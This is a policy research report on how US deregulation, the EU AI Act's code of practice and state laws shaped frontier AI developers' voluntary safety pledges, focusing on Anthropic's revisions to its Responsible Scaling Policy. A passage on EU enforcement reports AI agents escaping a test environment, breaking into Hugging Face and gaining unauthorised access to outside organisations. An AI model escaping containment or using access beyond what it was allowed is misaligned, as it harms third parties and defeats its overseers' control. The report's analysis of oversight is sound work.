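The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a set of annotated excerpts from the plan published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes the criticism that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". On this view, the order mattered less for what it required than for the stricter rules that might have followed. If developers saw it the same way, revoking the order reduced the threat of regulation by much more than the loss of the reporting requirement alone would suggest.

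The plan also made enforcement of existing law less likely. It called for a review of the investigations the Federal Trade Commission had opened under Biden, to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". Officials were to seek changes to the commission's past orders and settlements for the same reason. Axios (2025) interpreted the plan as permission for the industry to move as fast as it wanted.

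State laws were harder for the administration to stop. CEI's *The unfinished state AI regulation debate* recounts that the Senate had rejected a moratorium on them three weeks earlier. The plan therefore proposed limiting AI-related federal funding for states with burdensome rules. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS thought how much this deterred states would depend on how broadly officials interpreted "AI-related".

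### What the administration kept

The federal government remained interested in dangerous models despite the retreat. The Action Plan assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models with their developers for risks such as help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Caleb Withers of CNAS noted that it had at first been unclear whether the centre would survive the change of president. CSIS points out that the plan also supported research on how to interpret and control AI systems, although few details have emerged about how the administration would carry this out.

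CAISI cannot issue regulations, but the law firm Steptoe observed that the centre's evaluations could prompt regulators to act, particularly if the tests revealed risks that existing rules could address. A developer that let the centre test its models might therefore be helping to build the case for regulation, or might equally be showing that regulation was unnecessary.

The plan recommended a binding rule in one area, the purchase of synthetic DNA. Every institution with federal research funding would have to buy it only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The plan recommended enforcing this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The administration thus accepted that voluntary promises might not be enough to prevent the misuse of biology, but it proposed a binding rule for laboratories that buy DNA and left cooperation by AI developers voluntary.

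The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024 outlasted both the revocation and the institute's change of name. CSIS describes them as still existing in 2026. This counts against a simple version of the theory, in which companies abandon voluntary commitments as soon as the threat of regulation recedes. However, the agreements' survival does not show how much access the companies gave or how long the tests lasted.

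### Anthropic's pledges and its practice

After the revocation, some AI professionals told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that the move would give companies permission to push back against safety efforts. Others thought it left room for careful companies to keep shaping the rules.

Anthropic changed its published commitments within about six weeks. In early March 2025 The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed commitments made under Biden from its website. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, they included pledges to research AI discrimination and to share information on managing AI risks. Anthropic kept its commitments on AI-generated sexual abuse images and appears to have given no notice of the change. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly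 Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then said that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments.

Anthropic's later account of its work is consistent with Clark's assurance. In its Transparency Hub, last updated on 28 August 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it studied the social effects of its models, including discrimination, and researched discriminatory outputs. It also said it shared information through the Frontier Model Forum and worked with CAISI and its British counterpart on independent testing. Anthropic thus reported that it was still doing both kinds of work after removing its pledges to do them.

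That account comes from the company itself and gives no budgets, staff numbers or testing times for this work, so outsiders cannot tell whether it grew or shrank. Still, the account shows that a deleted pledge may reveal little about practice. The two versions of the website, compared on their own, suggest a retreat from discrimination research that may not have happened at Anthropic.

Removing the White House pledges from a web page did not release Anthropic from similar promises it had made elsewhere. On the hub, Anthropic links its risk assessments, security and public reporting to the Seoul commitments and to a code of conduct agreed by the G7 governments, and notes "considerable overlap" between the voluntary frameworks it joined. It was still citing both on its website in July 2026.

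### Competing explanations for the change

The timing fits the theory that a weaker threat of regulation leads companies to weaken their promises. The removal of a pledge to share information about risks fits it too, since such a pledge loses much of its political value when officials no longer plan to regulate.

Competition explains these two deletions less well. A company that wanted to catch up with a rival would gain more from shortening its tests than from abandoning research on discrimination. Anthropic might have wanted more freedom to keep information from competitors, but it said in August that it was still sharing safety research through an industry body.

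A different kind of government pressure may best explain what happened to the discrimination pledge. The order that revoked Biden's AI policy also attacked federal diversity programmes. Three days later, Order 14179 called for AI free from "engineered social agendas", and in July the Action Plan proposed that the government buy large language models only from developers whose systems were free of "top-down ideological bias". A company that hoped to sell to the government had reason to stop advertising its work on discrimination. If it stopped for that reason, it was responding to a new threat from Washington while the threat of regulation faded.

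Anthropic also took up one of the new administration's causes. In its August account, the company said it was investing in cybersecurity education for schoolchildren as part of the White House's Pledge to America's Youth. If developers choose their public promises to suit whoever is in office, a new president will change what they promise to work on, even when the total voluntary effort stays the same.

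More capable models also complicate the test. Under the policy that Anthropic described in August 2025, it had to add safeguards when a model reached certain thresholds, including one for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company following such a policy will do more safety work as its models improve, even if the threat of regulation is falling, so stronger safeguards on a new model would not refute the theory. A better test is whether the company requires the same safeguards at the same level of danger as before. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) reports that Anthropic did loosen a central part of this policy, its promise to halt development if its safeguards fell behind. It did so in February 2026, more than a year after the revocation, which leaves much more time for other causes.

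To find out whether the companies most exposed to federal rules changed their conduct most, researchers would have to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, model by model, on how long they tested, what they published and when. Showing a decline requires scores from more than one year, so the testing figures in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, for example, would have to be compared with the same companies' results on the same criteria from before January 2025. Without these comparisons, the evidence that the federal retreat weakened developers' promises is suggestive for one company, and the retreat's effect on safety work across the industry remains unproven.

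## Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the promise it loosened in February 2026. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level required stricter safeguards than the one below. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, the company wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". By "scaling" it meant making models more capable, through more computing power or better algorithms. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's reply to the British government, called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

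### The promise from 2023 to 2025

The first version left Anthropic little room to use competitors as an excuse. Anthropic judged a model's danger against what people could already do with tools such as search engines, so a model could move to a lower safety level if dangerous information became widely available. But the company excluded other developers' models from that baseline. It wrote in a footnote that if a rival's model posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

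Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the policy more flexible but kept the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company doubled the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. A model with that ability would now lead to more testing and faster preparation.

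Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, was the last version with the full promise. In it, Anthropic promised that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed third-level security (ASL-3) before that security was ready, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". The promise was already conditional on rivals' behaviour nine months before Anthropic removed it, because a footnote allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

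| Version | Effective date | Political setting | Promise to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Two months after the White House commitments | Made |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Two weeks after the veto of SB 1047 | Kept, with less frequent testing |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Ten weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order | Kept, with new danger thresholds |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Federal retreat under way | Kept, but ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
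| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Eleven weeks after the order against state AI laws | Replaced by a narrower, conditional promise |

### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it believes the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

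Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required that a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress have, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing it. Version 3.0 instead recommends roughly that level of security to the industry. Anthropic's own plan at this stage is to complete ambitious security research projects, keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search those records for threats.

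The company also has to publish two new kinds of document, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The roadmap sets goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as intended). These are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and Anthropic grades its own progress. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether their benefits justify the risks. Outside experts have to review a report only if it covers an extremely capable model and the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk.

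A limited promise to delay remains in an appendix. Anthropic would delay development and deployment if it had, or would soon have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic would also delay if every competitor with such a model had strong safeguards and its own were weaker. But the policy doesn't require any delay if even one competitor without strong safeguards is close behind, which is when a promise to pause would be hardest to keep.

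Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April, it clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) named "an anti-regulatory political climate" as one of three causes of the change. It wrote that government action on AI safety had been slow and that discussion of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". The company had originally hoped governments would help coordinate safeguards by the time models became dangerous enough to need more protection than any single company could provide.

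Another cause was the difficulty of providing that protection alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The remaining cause was a "zone of ambiguity" in testing. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. A laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

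Anthropic puts more weight on rivals in the policy itself. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for the problem before any pause had put it behind.

News reports also emphasised competition. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said the old policy's shortcomings could hinder its ability to compete. The announcement doesn't say this directly, although the argument about rivals setting the pace comes close. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* treated competition as part of the reasoning and quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if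 competitors are blazing ahead". It added that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow development alone without regulatory input. Semafor's account is closer to Anthropic's documents because it connects competition to the lack of regulation.

### Was it ever a commitment?

Some critics thought the old promise had never been worth much. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. The blogger thezvi takes the promise more seriously. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he sees its removal as the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government, though he accepts that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to change it.

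Some readers disagreed with Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky about how binding the promise had been. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his post on the forum LessWrong, one reader recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees had said that the policy bound the company. Another argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses in case rivals did not cooperate.

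This dispute bears on whether the promise could have held off a law, because in Lyon and Maxwell's model a revocable pledge deters a campaign for one only if breaking the pledge would harm the company. Anthropic's reputation did suffer somewhat, but not enough to prevent the change.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* defends the revision on balance, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI also cautions that the effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies react. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and a weaker policy at Anthropic could lead them to weaken theirs.

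### Testing the explanations

The dates only loosely fit the explanation that Anthropic removed the promise because the threat of federal regulation had weakened. Anthropic kept the promise for thirteen months after Trump revoked Biden's order, including through two revisions of the policy. One of those revisions added a threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme. If Anthropic had made the promise only to please the federal government, it could have removed it much sooner. But the internal push for the new policy began in February 2025, a month after the revocation, so the decision may have come sooner after the political change than the publication date suggests.

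Anthropic's statements show that the political climate mattered, but Anthropic presents its policy as a step towards a law that would also bind its rivals. In the theory of preemptive self-regulation, companies act to prevent such a law. A defender in the LessWrong discussion wrote that the plan behind such policies "heavily depends on them translating into regulation", which he now considered extremely unlikely. The promise would become less attractive once Washington lost interest in regulation, whether Anthropic wanted to encourage a law or prevent one. But in version 3.0 Anthropic also calls for third parties to oversee all frontier developers, possibly through national regulation. A company trying to avert a law would have little reason to announce that it couldn't make AI safe by itself.

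One smaller deletion fits the theory better. In version 2.2 Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed safeguards above the second level, but the governance commitments in version 3.0 do not include this promise. Competition can hardly explain the omission, because a notice takes almost no time. The promise may have become unnecessary, since Anthropic had been applying third-level safeguards since May 2025. The company also added a duty to report what it did to encourage regulation if it justifies going ahead by pointing to the risks its rivals create.

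Competition is the explanation that the policy's text supports most strongly. In 2023 Anthropic refused to treat rivals' risks as an excuse for its own. By May 2025 a footnote allowed it to lower its requirements because of a rival, and in 2026 the remaining promise to delay depended on what rivals had built and how safe it was. The result resembles a strategy in Han and colleagues' model of an AI race, in which developers act safely only with partners who have made the same pledge. But competition and the lack of federal regulation are not fully separate explanations, because a law that bound every developer would have prevented careless rivals from gaining an advantage over a company that paused.

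Measurement problems partly explain why the change came when it did. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 2.2 already covered such uncertainty. If the company could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic could have kept this rule and accepted that it might have to pause without proof of danger. It dropped the rule because such a pause would have been expensive and, in its view, would probably not have persuaded anyone else to stop.

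State and European laws could also have made an ambitious promise legally riskier. By February 2026 California and New York had passed laws requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, and the EU's code of practice called for them too. If an authority can penalise a company for breaking its published framework, the company has a reason to promise less. The arrival of regulation would then have weakened the promise, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

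Anthropic separated its legal duties from its voluntary policy. In version 3.0 of the policy, it declined to adopt any law's definition of catastrophic risk, and it handles legal requirements in other documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. The separation may have been a precaution against liability, but it also weakens the explanation that Anthropic removed the pause because of legal risk. Anthropic could have left the pause in the voluntary policy, where the risk of a penalty should have been lower. It did not mention legal risk among its reasons, and this explanation has less direct evidence than the others.

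### Did the safety work shrink too?

Anthropic's published safety work did not shrink in the months after the change. Earlier, the company had published a report on its third-level safeguards in May 2025, system cards for its models and, in February 2026, a report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging its work. With version 3.0, it released its first Risk Report, which covered all its publicly available models, and its first Roadmap. It also promised to maintain or improve its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including automated filters on what users ask and models answer.

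By 2 April Anthropic had met two of its Roadmap goals, which were to launch the security research projects and to complete an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both goals were modest, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had met them. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. It also withheld Mythos from the public that month, so it was still willing to restrict a release after removing the promise.

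None of this shows how thoroughly Anthropic tested its models before and after the change. The documents do not compare weeks of testing, staff numbers or outside testers' access. Version 2.2 included an estimate that third-level security would occupy 5–10% of employees, but version 3.0 has no comparable figure. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule rather than with each release, although it must publish a discussion of any new public model significantly more capable than those in the latest report.

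Removing the promise may have its largest effect later. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build stronger safeguards, because it needed them before it could release more capable models. The safeguards required at the next levels would have been much harder to achieve, and the company rewrote the policy before its models reached those levels. If it misses a Roadmap goal, it has to say so publicly, but it no longer has to stop training.

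## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Anthropic had already signed the code of practice for the EU AI Act when it loosened its promise to pause in February 2026. Under the code, a developer should release a powerful model only once it judges the model's risks acceptable. The Act's duties for model developers took effect on 2 August 2025, while the US federal government was retreating from AI regulation. The threat of European regulation could therefore explain why some safety effort continued after the American threat faded, if developers took the European threat seriously and the rules required more than they were already doing.

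### Compulsory duties, optional code

Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document how the model works, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The safety duties, such as evaluation and incident reporting, apply only to models that could pose "systemic risks". The EU puts models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations in this category, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both exceeded this threshold, which is a tenth of California's.

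The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, so the Commission had independent experts write a code, which it published on 10 July 2025. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 participants contributed. Under the chapter on safety and security, developers must examine every such model for four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must set measurable limits on acceptable risk in advance, so that they can't relax them just before a launch, and write a safety framework and a report on each model.

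A company that doesn't sign the code still has to "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A developer might therefore sign to earn lenient treatment under rules it can no longer prevent, which is the reason Maxwell gives for some early self-restraint.

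The code may be less optional in practice than it looks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology policy, told Portuguese reporters in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). CSIS reads that requirement as part of the code but not the Act. If the Commission holds every developer to the code's standard, a company avoids few obligations by refusing to sign.

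### A known law with uncertain enforcement

For the first year after the duties took effect, the Commission could do little to a developer that ignored them. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025) calls this a one-year enforcement gap, during which the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of scientists. The Commission's full powers began on 2 August 2026, but enforcement begins a year later for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect.

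The Commission's AI Office can now demand technical documents, evaluate models and order a developer to correct problems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and losing the European market could cost it far more. If it saw a 10% chance of the maximum fine, it would have reason to spend up to €60 million to avoid it.

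The law has already passed, so the main uncertainty in this threat is enforcement. Shortly before its powers began, the AI Office had 140 staff, with 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. This is a small team for examining the most advanced models of several large companies. But the Commission was willing to punish American technology companies. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

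### Signatories and refusers

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It accepted that part of the code promotes safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It still has to meet the Act's duties on transparency and copyright, but must show in some other way that it does. In a comparison of safety effort, xAI therefore belongs with the signatories.

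The best available comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could impose fines. The table combines the Commission's list with results from Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

| Developer | Code of practice | Result in the index | Reviewers said it had weakened or dropped a commitment to pause |
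|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 1st, C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | Signed | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Signed (as Google) | C | Yes |
| Meta | Refused | 4th, up from 6th | Yes |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | 7th, down from 4th; failed | Not named |
| Mistral | Signed | Failed | Not named |

Signing the code does not separate the careful developers from the rest. Meta rose in the AI Safety Index after refusing to sign, while xAI fell after signing the Safety and Security chapter. Mistral signed the whole code and received a failing grade. As a French company it can hardly avoid European law, so its grade counts against the prediction that the companies most exposed to regulation make the most effort, though Mistral is also much smaller than its American rivals. The grades cover governance and transparency as well as technical risk, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026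 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they do not certify how safely any model performs.

If developers are responding to the law itself, those that signed the code should differ little from those that refused, because the Act binds Meta as much as OpenAI. The index offers some support for this explanation, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Because the American and European deadlines fell in the same period, the index cannot show how much of the change was due to Europe.

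### How much the code adds

A code that only copied existing practice would produce little extra effort, but CSET wrote in July 2025 that the safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives that view some support. It scored twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 54%.

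All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The code asks for measurable limits, so signatories would have to do something new on this point. The gap is less certain on other points because the study did not use the code as its standard. It also scored what companies wrote, not how they tested their models.

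The code lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company can comply by setting a generous limit. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that industry participation significantly shaped the code, and cites a June 2025 article by Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. By then the Act had been law for about a year and companies could not stop it, but they could still try to make compliance cheaper.

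Outsiders may not be able to see what the code achieves. Signatories give their frameworks to the AI Office, but CSET points out that they have to publish only summaries, and only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the European market. The code could therefore lead a developer to test its models more thoroughly without improving the developer's rank in any public index.

CSET saw a good chance that the code would affect models worldwide, because developers must apply it to the model itself and are unlikely to train a separate one for Europe. This argument is persuasive for testing and for protecting model weights, which a company can't easily do for one continent only. It is less persuasive for incident reports, which go to European officials, or for filters that a company can switch on in one region. CSET also made its prediction before the duties applied. In September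 2026 the Commission declined to say which versions of the most advanced models were available in the EU, so outsiders could not easily check whether Europeans were getting the same versions as users elsewhere.

### Pressure to loosen the rules

The Trump administration objected to the code as soon as companies began signing it, and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. If developers expected the Commission to give in to this pressure, they had less reason to prepare for enforcement.

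In 2026, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed part of the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used in sensitive decisions such as hiring, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. The delay did not reduce the separate duties of model developers, and the Commission's powers over those developers began on schedule. It may still have encouraged developers to hope for further concessions.

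The same package also made the Act stricter, so Europe was not simply following the US retreat from regulation. From 2 December 2026, it banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

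### The first months of enforcement

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some requests covered model security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

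It is not entirely clear whether the requests were binding. Mondaq describes them as legally binding, but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, though it risks a fine for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, Mondaq says, the Commission can require the information. Virkkunen said in November that every company had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

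In the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could use its new powers to recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

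*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged the documents insufficient and used its powers to send formal requests.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover models that are still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during tests but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, European law did not require developers to contain their models during tests, so containing them was voluntary safety effort. Even on the official's reading, the Act would apply to a developer only after containment had failed.

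On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe and what they had changed since. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Euronews had called the matter an investigation in October, but she described investigations as a possible next step. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaigners and researchers wrote to EU leaders later that month, urging the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Until then, the Commission's only known measures against frontier developers had been requests for information.

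### Could Europe have sustained the effort?

European law can plausibly explain why developers kept testing models and expanding their safety frameworks after Washington lost interest. This continued work is weaker evidence that they were trying to preempt regulation, because the Act has required much of it since August 2025, including during the year without enforcement.

Promises to pause are harder for the theory to explain. Four leading developers weakened theirs as European enforcement approached, so the remaining threat of regulation was not enough to preserve them. The code may explain why. A company that follows it must find a model's risk acceptable before release, but the company chooses the acceptable level and can meet that standard without promising to stop training. Developers seem to have kept the kinds of effort that European law requires and loosened a promise that went further.

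Anthropic's offer to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos looks more like a response to upcoming regulation. Anthropic made the offer in the months before August 2026, while Virkkunen was saying that access to models would become mandatory, where necessary, once the AI Office had its full powers. But Anthropic was also giving other vetted organisations access, so it may have made the offer for security reasons alone. The Act is an even weaker explanation for the agreements that let CAISI test models in the United States, because it does not require developers to open their models to an American agency.

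## US state laws and the attempts to override them

As the federal government backed away from regulating AI in 2025, California and New York passed laws on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. Illinois followed in July 2026. The White House repeatedly tried to stop states from passing such laws. Developers deciding how much safety work to do therefore had to guess both what states would require and whether the federal government would override those requirements.

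### What the laws require

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the new law took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

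Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders were involved in them. They must also regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

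New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will likewise require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. This power may matter more than the fines, because the office could tighten the requirements without another legislative vote.

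Illinois' SB 315 is the first of these laws to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law also sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence and requires that they be screened for conflicts of interest.

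The table compares the three laws. The New York penalties and reporting deadline come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and the Illinois deadline comes from a Particle News digest, *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*.

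| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Revenue above which the fullest duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if someone may soon die or be badly hurt | 72 hours | 72 hours |
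| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

California passed two more laws on outside assessment in 2026. SB 813 sets up "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

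According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 813, the new organisations could judge whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance. A careful developer could then get outside certification of its voluntary effort. Tech trade associations opposed the bill even though developers do not have to use the scheme, perhaps because a voluntary standard can later become compulsory.

### How SB 53 makes a framework enforceable

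The California legislature wrote in its findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Their voluntary effort therefore served as a template for the law, although under the theory of preemptive self-regulation it should have made the law seem unnecessary.

SB 53 lets each large developer decide what its framework says, but makes it a violation of state law for the developer to break it. The law also bars developers from making materially misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can change its framework at any time, including to weaken its commitments, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

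The state enforces text that the company itself writes, so vague wording is safer for the company than precise wording. The penalties are only a modest deterrent. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. A company that saved $10 million by skipping a safeguard would still have saved money if the state proved nine violations and won the maximum for each. The European Commission can fine a model developer 3% of its worldwide turnover.

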